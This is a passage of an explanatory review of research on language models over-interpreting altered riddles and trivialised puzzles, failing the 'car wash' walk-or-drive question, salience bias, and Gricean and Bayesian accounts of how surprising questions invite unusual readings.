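| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the genuine riddles and worst on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only about 3% of its answers to altered riddles, while every other model did so in more than a third. Thinking may have helped it but can't be enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reasoned too and got only 47% right. These results predate the models released since mid-2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is a reason not to assume that newer models fail in the same way.

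Memorizing a riddle helped models solve it but hurt their performance on the altered version. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. At those rates, an 85% chance of solving the genuine riddle would rise to about 89%, and a 50% chance of answering the altered one correctly would fall to about 43%.

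That effect is modest, and memorization clearly isn't the only factor. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro continued the same share of riddles almost word for word, yet Claude got 35% of the altered versions right and Gemini got 86%.

### Debatable answers and two ways of scoring

Some of the altered questions are less straightforward than they look. One asks when Christmas ends, and the answer key lists 25 December, though many Christians would say early January. Another asks how many bananas you can eat if your stomach is completely full. The key lists zero, though most people with a full stomach could still eat a bite. A third asks which is largest, "a tiny triangle, a medium circle, or a large rectangle". The original riddle compares the shapes by the number of letters in their names. "Rectangle" is also the longest of the three names here, so a model that counts letters still gets the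 right answer.

The wording can also prompt a search for tricks. Nine of the 30 altered questions ask how something ordinary is possible. People seldom ask that about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, so asking it suggests that something needs explaining. The genuine riddles vary too, since five need only literal reasoning according to the answer key, such as one about an animal that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one (a kitten).

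Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per question, but while grading they found that other answers sometimes worked too. They made a more permissive score their main one and also reported the strict score. The permissive score accepts the answer that the cowboy left on a Monday and his horse is named Sunday. This answer fits the facts but still over-interprets the question, so accuracy alone undercounts how often models look for tricks.

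The choice of scoring scheme matters most for people's results on genuine riddles, which rise from 36.7% under strict scoring to 50.5% under permissive scoring. Their results on altered riddles hardly change (77.4% and 80.5%). All nine models did worse on altered riddles than on genuine ones under both schemes. Under permissive scoring, every model also used the right kind of reasoning for the question less often on altered riddles, but under strict scoring the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro was no longer statistically significant.

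Ambiguity can't explain most of the models' errors, because people got 80.5% of the same altered questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86%. Another weakness of the comparison with people is that each person saw genuine and altered riddles side by side, and could learn from the first few that some questions were plain. The models couldn't learn this because they saw every question on its own.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

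Logic puzzles show a similar effect. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit to each. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colours unchanged or changes it by 3. If all the chameleons matched, there would be none of the other two colours, so the difference between those two would be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, so none can reach zero in steps of 3.

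The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

All ten models did worse on the trivial versions. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off fell from 77.3% to 48.5%. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87.6% to 59.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%.

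Four people then read the solutions and looked for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. OpenAI's o1 got 39 of the trivial versions wrong, and 32 of those solutions contained such leftovers. In 22 of them, the solution was almost exactly the one to the original puzzle. Some correct answers also contained leftovers. On the chameleon question, o1 correctly answered "yes" but adapted its argument from the original proof and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

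Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the easy problems to find out whether the models were unable to solve them or were misled by familiar wording. In one problem, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models in this test did better on the reworded problems, by between 5 percentage points (o3) and 19 (GPT-4o), so familiar wording was part of the trouble. But they still scored only 48% to 80% on questions that the researchers meant to be obvious.

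Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 variants of 25 puzzles. They report that the leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models, prompted to reason step by step, got between 22% and 50%.

In one of the original puzzles, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions, which must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days. One model still chose the lions and justified its choice with the false claim that lions can't survive for three days without food or water.

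Other variants are poor tests of over-interpretation. In one, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. In the answer key, the chance that two collide is zero because they all walk the same way. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, which is correct for the original riddle, where each ant picks its own direction at random. The altered phrase makes little sense, so it is reasonable to assume a slip in the wording. In another variant, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald, which is a new trick. The scores on this benchmark therefore measure a mixture of over-interpretation, reasonable guessing and ordinary failure to solve a riddle.

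### Where thinking helped and where it hurt

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without long reasoning on PuzzleTrivial, 80 questions they made by editing ten classic puzzles. When an edit left several possible answers, they added an instruction, such as to find the simplest valid solution. Each model tried every question 16 times.

One question alters a puzzle about rabbits in which every mature pair produces a new pair each month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model considered the literal reading, rejected it as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another question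 looked like the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, but included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated that statement as a typing error.

The table shows these results alongside similar comparisons from the other two studies. Accuracies can be compared within a row but not between studies, because the studies used different questions.

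| Test | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Accuracy, less | Accuracy, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Same model, thinking on | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, thinking off | Same model, thinking on | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Jang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | Same model, thinking on | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Jang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Same model, thinking on | 65.9% | 65.6% |
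| Jang and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |
| Malek and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53% | 36% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | GPT-4o | o3 | 29.5% | 59.7% |

The first four rows are the fairest test of thinking, because only the thinking setting changes. Three of these models scored 20 to 30 points lower with thinking on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both settings, so these rows compare shorter reasoning with longer reasoning. All four rows use the same ten puzzles, so a few puzzles could account for much of the drop.

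The other rows compare different models, and the last gives the strongest evidence in favor of reasoning models. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong and failed only 3 that GPT-4o got right. But o3 is also newer and generally stronger.

Jang and colleagues checked whether the models had missed the changed condition by having another model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response took the question's conditions into account. For Qwen3-32B, the share that did rose from 84% with thinking off to 96% with thinking on, while accuracy fell by 30 points. Its responses usually took the change into account but still reached a wrong answer. The judge has more chances to find the condition mentioned in a longer response, so the rise may mean little, but missed conditions can't explain the drop in accuracy.

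The researchers also measured how far each chain of thought drifted towards the original solution. They split it into $p$ paragraphs, turned each paragraph $r_i$ into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with written solutions to the original and the altered problem. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

$$S = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\left[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\right]$$

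$\cos$ is a standard measure of similarity, and the bracket equals 1 when the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. If 9 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 45%. Accuracy barely depended on the ratio up to about 40%, so a model can evidently recall the old solution for a while and still recover. Beyond that, accuracy fell steeply. In the wrong responses of reasoning models, the drift also grew worse as the reasoning went on.

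Stopping a model's reasoning early can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the problem. On 34 altered problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a 2,000-token reasoning limit raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 29.6% to 51.5%. On the original problems, the same limit lowered it from 72.8% to 28.7%. A user who doesn't know which kind of problem they have can't tell which limit to set.

### Recall, habit or reasonable inference

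Models may look for tricks in plain questions for at least three reasons. A model may recall the stored answer to a familiar riddle. It may generally tend to look for tricks in anything written like a riddle. Or it may reasonably guess that the user meant the usual riddle and got a word wrong.

If models make these errors because they recall the original riddle, their wrong answers should match the original riddle's answer, better-known riddles should cause more errors, and new wording should help. Each prediction has some support. The solutions from o1 contained parts left over from the original puzzles, better recall of a riddle was associated with more errors on its altered version, and rewording the trivial puzzles raised every model's score.

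The post *the base model lens* uses this explanation to argue that such failures show nothing about the limits of a model's ability. In its account, variants of a famous riddle are rare in pre-training, so the model never learns when to suppress the internal machinery behind the memorized answer. That machinery survives later training, and a variant activates it strongly enough to override the model's better reasoning. The post compares this to driving a car with inverted steering, where an experienced driver's reflexes get in the way even though the driver fully understands the situation.

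The post's own example is flawed because it prints the ordinary surgeon riddle, to which "the boy's mother" is the correct answer. Willison's version illustrates the point better, and Claude Sonnet 4's immediate correction suggests that the model could handle the plain reading all along. The gains from rewording also fit the idea of a reflex that hides a real ability. However, the post doesn't examine a model's internals to show that such a mechanism exists. Its claim about ability is also too strong, since models still failed at least a fifth of the puzzles after rewording. And if reasoning well only required overcoming a reflex, more reasoning should usually help, but it made both Qwen3 models much worse. The post does acknowledge that a model can detect the change and still give the old answer.

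If models instead have a general habit of looking for tricks, they should invent new ones when the old one doesn't fit, and should go wrong even on riddle-shaped questions that have no famous original. Claude Sonnet 4's answer about the surgeon shows signs of both recall and habit. The crash must have come from the stored riddle. But the stored answer, that the surgeon is the mother, was impossible for an "emphatically male" surgeon, and the model found another twist instead of taking the sentence at face value. There is also weak evidence of a habit in Qwen3.5, which continued only 3% of the genuine riddles almost word for word but looked for tricks in about 42% of its answers to altered ones. However, it paraphrased many riddles closely, so it may have remembered their answers without the exact words.

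The 90.8% figure can't show whether models recall answers or habitually look for tricks, because it counts both remembered and newly invented tricks. Plain questions written from scratch in the style of a riddle would be a better test. A model that only recalls answers should get them right, while one that habitually looks for tricks should still get them wrong. The reworded puzzles come closest to this test. The improvement on them supports recall, and the remaining failures may come from habit or inability.

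Assuming that "Monday" is a slip can be reasonable when nearly everyone who types something close to the cowboy riddle wants the riddle. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people type something close to it. Of these, 990 want the riddle, and 1% of them type "Monday" by mistake. The other 10 mean the plain question. About 10 of the people who typed "Monday" therefore made a slip and 10 meant it, so assuming a slip is right about half the time.

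If models reason like this, they should stop looking for tricks once the wording rules out a typing error, but they misread "emphatically male" and "permanently infertile", which nobody types by accident. An explicit reminder should also help if models reason this way. On the altered AIME problems, Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the question had no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. Three versions of this reminder raised accuracy from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, with margins of error of 6 to 8 points. Some of the errors may have come from distrust of the question, but most remained after the reminder.

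Fascendini and colleagues grant that looking for a trick could be statistically rational if nearly all riddle-like text in the training data has one. They argue that what we call this behavior makes no difference, because either way the models do not check whether the particular question needs a trick. This describes the typical error fairly, but it is too sweeping for models that took altered riddles literally in about half of their answers. It also doesn't settle whether looking for a trick was a mistake in each case. For the ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction", it is sensible to assume a slip in the wording. For the cowboy who leaves on Monday, a good guesser might also suspect a slip, but would notice that the question as written already has an answer.

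## The car wash question, and how thinking too little can look like overthinking

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

This failure differs from the ones on altered riddles. The car wash question had no famous original whose answer a model could have memorised, and a model gets it wrong by missing a real catch, an unstated requirement, rather than by inventing one.

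Thinking too little can still look like overthinking, because many wrong answers came with long justifications. One reply in Opper's *10x run results*, a file of raw answers to the car wash question, gives four numbered reasons for walking, including parking and the environment. It then recommends walking there and driving the "newly cleaned car home". A LessWrong post, *The Car Wash Problem*, describes such replies as fluent lectures on the benefits of walking that overlook what the user wants to do.

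However, a long justification can contain little thought about the problem. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) sorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers. About 70% considered only distance, and about 20% added other arguments for walking, such as saving fuel. Only about 10% mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but still recommended walking.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

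Four days after the Mastodon post, Opper, which sells access to many developers' models through one service, published its own test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Each of the 53 models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field for its reasoning. In a single run, 11 models chose driving and 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then ran each model ten more times.

| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Which models |
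|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and others |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models and others |

Over all 530 runs, the models were right 106 times, or 20%. The repeats also showed that some correct first answers were lucky. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving in the single run because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

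Every model ran on its provider's default settings, so some reasoned before answering and others did not. The closest comparison is between two versions of Grok 4.1. The reasoning version was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation, was right every time.

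The format probably affected the answers. The forced choice prevented models from asking where the car was, and the required reasoning field made them give a justification even if they would not otherwise have written one. Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, since its article recommends the company's own tools for giving models more context.

The survey company Rapidata asked about 10,000 people the same forced-choice question, and 71.5% said drive. That beats 46 of the 53 models, not 48 as Wunderlich writes, because seven models scored 80% or more in the article's own results.

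With so many respondents, the sampling error is under one percentage point, but how carefully people read the question is much less certain. Rapidata's respondents answer short questions in mobile apps instead of watching an advertisement, and they gain nothing by being right. The 71.5% result for "drive" would occur if 57% of respondents pressed a button at random, with half of them hitting "drive" by chance, and everyone else read the question properly and chose "drive". It would also occur if only 20% pressed at random and about 77% of the careful readers chose "drive". The survey can't distinguish these cases, so its result describes people answering quickly with nothing at stake.

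### Distance against purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the purpose of the trip each affect a model's answer. They used seven models that anyone can download, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI. The models wrote no reasoning. The researchers added "Final:" after the question and calculated the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. They combined these into a score:

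$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking, a negative one favours driving, and zero means the two are equally likely. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ran from +2.2, or odds of 9 to 1 for walking, to +13.8, or about a million to one. GPT-OSS-120B scored −2.4, or 11 to 1 for driving. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby shop. Across all three situations, the six failing models got 9 of 108 questions right.

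The next step was to vary the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compare the car wash with a control question about going out for coffee. For coffee, walking makes sense when the shop is near and driving when it is far. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, scores for the car wash fell with distance much as they did for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

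$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is the effect of the purpose, which was negative in every model.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Coffee: driving first wins at | Car wash: driving first wins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
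| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, changing the purpose from coffee to a car wash cut the odds of walking from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1, a large effect but not large enough to change the answer. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right even though changing the purpose had less effect on it than on most of the models that failed. Its preference for walking was so weak, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, that a small effect was enough.

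Li and colleagues call the effect of the purpose roughly constant. The two curves have similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but curves can correlate highly even when the gap between them changes. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres and 4.9 on average, so "roughly constant" describes that model only loosely.

These scores also show only which answer a model favours before it reasons. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres, which suggests that a forced direct answer is a poor guide to the answer it would give after reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in this test but was right in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. The two tests differed in wording and format, so it isn't clear whether written reasoning led the model away from the right answer.

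### Questions in pairs

A model that simply favours driving can say "drive" without taking the car into account. To check for this, the same researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday questions that each come in two versions. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement, for example by making the item a lamp instead of a couch that is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a question only if at least four of them agreed on the answer.

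In July 2026 they gave both versions to ten models, seven times each, with default reasoning settings. The table shows seven of the ten models. The last column covers the 16 questions that, like the car wash question, require an object to be at the destination.

| | Followed the requirement when it applied | Followed it when it had been removed | Right on car-wash-type questions |
|---|---|---|---|
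| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | – |

Most models handled other kinds of hidden requirement well, so the car wash question belongs to an unusually hard type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

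The middle column shows the opposite error, acting on a requirement that wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 18% of its answers, though it never missed a real requirement. This error is closer to over-interpretation than the car wash failure is. The human raters made it in 10% of their judgements, but that figure understates their error rate because the researchers used the same judgements to select the questions.

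### Salience bias

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe the car wash failure as an example of salience bias, the tendency to work with striking details, such as numbers, while overlooking something the task depends on. In July 2026 they published SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 impossible requests full of figures that could prompt a model to calculate. One involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another involves refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The right response is to point out the problem instead of producing a plan.

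Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, answering 54.8% of requests correctly, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (23.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (27.7%), so a chain of thought did not prevent the failure. Success rates were also lower on requests with more irrelevant numbers. But Wu and colleagues built the set by rewriting and selecting requests until a strong model failed them, so the scores are weak evidence of how often people would meet this failure in ordinary use, as the researchers acknowledge.

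Sometimes a model mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues report that the Chinese model GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the trap, not counting those where it refused at once. With those included, their figures imply a rate of about 62% for GLM-5.1 and 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but that the framing of the request suppresses it. As evidence, they took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the facts without the original task. More than 90% of the new responses were right. However, the models had already recognised the problem in those cases. The researchers did not repeat the test on cases where a model had never mentioned it, which made up 31% of responses even for Claude Opus 4.7. In those cases, the model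 may have lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

### Stating the goal first

If the car wash failure came from too much reasoning, making a model write more before it answers should not help. Jo tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently without thinking mode, and ran each prompt 20 times. The car wash in the question was 100 metres away.

| Instructions before the question | Right answers |
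|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Adviser, plus the STAR method | 85% |
| Adviser, STAR and the facts | 95% |

STAR is a formula for answering job interview questions by describing the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. A model that follows it has to write down the goal before it recommends anything. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful STAR runs, and in terms of the person in the 3 failures. Once the text contains "get your car to the car wash", "drive" is a much more likely continuation.

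The gain did not carry over to a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off. With the short STAR prompt, the model was right in all 100 runs. Jo then put the same STAR instructions inside the prompt for InterviewMate, an interview coaching product, which is more than 60 lines long. The model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

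Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before its reasons. In one reply from a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the runs. None of the 20 replies with the profile that scored zero mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model wasn't reaching the right conclusion after giving the wrong answer. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for STAR's four steps. Because Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, the perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to STAR.

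On CORE-100, Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from similar instructions. They told four models to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt produced a reliable improvement, and it was small. This may be partly because the answer format put the answer on the first line, before any visible reasoning.

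They also show how a prompt can seem to work when it doesn't. On an earlier set of 500 questions, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share it answered consistently right from 51.2% to 57.8%, but on the questions with a hidden requirement, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. Jo's studies used only the car wash question, where driving is always right, so they can't show whether STAR also makes a model recommend driving when walking would do.

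### Newer models and a famous question

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means* that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking turned off. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, partly supports this. In May 2026, chorrocks asked consumer chatbots a version of the question with the car wash 100 feet away, once per setting. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all answered "walk" with thinking off, and all except GPT-5.4 answered "drive" with thinking on. The four wrong answers with thinking off were identical word for word, so they may have come from one shared system and should not count as four separate failures.

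Other companies' models gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 passed when it could choose how much to reason. Grok 4.3 failed in its automatic mode after two seconds of thinking, but passed in a mode that took 23 seconds. Qwen3.6-Plus failed both with thinking on and with it off. Across all the runs that chorrocks had collected since March, wrong answers tended to be longer, with a median of 130 tokens compared with 20 for right ones, even though turning thinking on helped the GPT models.

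Later successes are harder to interpret because the question is now famous. Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, says that it no longer works as a challenge because "It's been learned." All six models chose correctly in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, but Sonar Pro's answer mentioned the "AI car wash test" and described how other models fail it. The poll was also easier because the options were to walk or to "take my car", and the second wording draws attention to the car.

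The question's fame can't explain every correct answer. Five models were right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs within days of the Mastodon post, almost certainly too early for their training to have included it. The underlying weakness has also outlasted the question's fame, since GPT-5.4 answered the original correctly in Opper's poll but got only 47% of the car-wash-type questions in CORE-100 right. New questions of this type are now a better test than the original. Stronger models have come out since these studies.

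### A missed requirement or a fair reading

"Walk" is a defensible answer. People seldom ask questions with obvious answers, so someone who asks whether to walk to a car wash may have left the car there already. Some replies make sense on this reading, such as Claude Opus 4.5's advice to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Wunderlich treats that advice as absurd because the car is at home, but the question doesn't say where the car is. The distance experiments can't rule this reading out either, since anyone who thought the car was already there would treat the trip much like one for coffee.

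But if this assumption caused most of the errors, stating where the car is should remove them. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other facts, that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, and the model still recommended walking in 70% of runs. When the model answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. That follow-up gives a strong hint, but the result suggests that the model could work out the requirement once something drew attention to it.

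Most of these failures are therefore best described as missed requirements. They are not harmful overthinking, because the models had no right answer to abandon, and those that improved with thinking on had been reasoning too little. The clearest exception is a DeepSeek R1 run that chorrocks recorded in April 2026 with thinking on. The model worked out that the answer was to drive, then began treating the question as a riddle and changed its answer to walk. When chorrocks repeated the test in May, after an update, R1 again called the question a riddle but kept the right answer.

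## Questions that are surprising to be asked

DeepSeek R1 treated the plain question about the car wash as a riddle, and chatbots that answer the mammoth question wrongly might be doing the same. Everyone knows that no mammoths were alive last December, so a listener may wonder why anyone would ask, and decide that the question must mean something else. If a chatbot answers "yes" for this reason, it is overthinking in a way that people would recognise. Testing this idea requires care because "surprise" can mean several things.

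### What counts as surprise

In information theory, the surprisal of an event $x$ is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 84% and "No" 11%, the surprisal is about 0.25 bits for "Yes" and 3.2 bits for "No". *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) lists this measure as Shannon surprise. The surprisal of a longer text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it.

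People generally take longer to read words with high surprisal, according to research reviewed in *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026). But surprisal differs from everyday surprise, which is a mismatch between what someone expected and what they met. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) criticises Shannon's measure for treating "unlikely" as "unexpected". If a stranger introduces himself as Ignatius Thistlewood, the name is extremely improbable, but the listener isn't surprised, because they expected a name and had no particular one in mind.

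Another measure, Bayesian surprise, is the amount by which an observation changes someone's beliefs. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) calculates it from the probabilities $\pi$ that a person gives to each hypothesis $h$ before and after the observation:

$$D = \sum_h \pi_{\text{before}}(h) \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(h)}{\pi_{\text{after}}(h)}$$

This is zero if the beliefs stay the same, however improbable the observation was.

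A question can also be unlikely because of its wording or because of the reason for asking it. "Pray, at what hour doth the pharmacy close?" has very unlikely wording, but the reason for asking is ordinary. "Is your kitchen still in your house?" uses everyday words, but the listener can't tell why anyone would ask. The mammoth question is like the kitchen question. Rare words and a strange request both make a sentence less probable, so a model's surprisal for the whole sentence can't distinguish between them.

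### The surprise explanation

The argument from surprise to "yes" has four steps.

1. A question is evidence of why someone asked it.
2. People seldom ask for information that is obvious to everyone.
3. An obvious question therefore makes any reading that would give someone a reason to ask it more probable.
4. On that reading, the answer that seemed absurd is correct.

The first two steps draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the situation requires. The last of these, the maxim of quantity, explains a standard example in Trott's *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?* A teacher who says that some students passed the test has not ruled out that all of them did, but listeners still infer that some failed, because a teacher whose students had all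 passed would have said so. Ginige Batlle and Rohde write in *Expectations in implicatures* that listeners interpret a remark against the alternatives they could reasonably have expected from the speaker.

The same reasoning applies to questions. In *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature*, a question is sincere only if the speaker wants to know the answer and believes the hearer knows it. If a speaker puts in more effort than their apparent goal requires, the hearer can infer a further goal. Someone who asks whether mammoths are extinct, but already knows they are, gains nothing from a plain answer, so the hearer has reason to look for another purpose.

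But a question can have another purpose without changing its meaning. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (2024) compares the hypothesis that a question is literal, meant to obtain information, with the hypothesis that it is rhetorical, meant to convey it. If the answer is obvious whatever the asker believes, the evidence favours the rhetorical hypothesis. The listener then changes their mind about why the person asked, but the obvious answer is still correct. The same is true when a teacher asks a question to check whether a pupil is listening. The surprise explanation therefore needs an odd question with a second reading that someone would plausibly ask about.

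### Working it through with Bayes' rule

Let $U$ be an unusual reading of the question, $L$ the plain reading about last December, and $Q$ the fact that someone asked. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the unusual reading after hearing the question:

$$P(U \mid Q) = \frac{P(Q \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(Q \mid U)\,P(U) + P(Q \mid L)\,P(L)}$$

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that the unusual reading starts with a probability of 5%. A person who had it in mind would ask the question with a probability of 0.05, while a person who meant last December would ask it with a probability of only 0.001. Then

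$$P(U \mid Q) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.05}{0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.001 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0025}{0.00345} \approx 72\%$$

The unusual reading started out 19 times less probable than the plain one, but it is now the better guess because a person who means it is 50 times more likely to ask the question. The next table shows the results for other ratios, with the same 5% starting point.

| Situation | Chance of asking, unusual reading | Chance of asking, plain reading | Unusual reading after the question | Surprisal | Change in belief |
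|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unusual reading gives a reason to ask | 0.05 | 0.001 | 72% | 8.2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Neither reading gives a reason to ask | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5% | 10.0 bits | 0 |
| Both readings give a reason to ask | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 4.3 bits | 0 |

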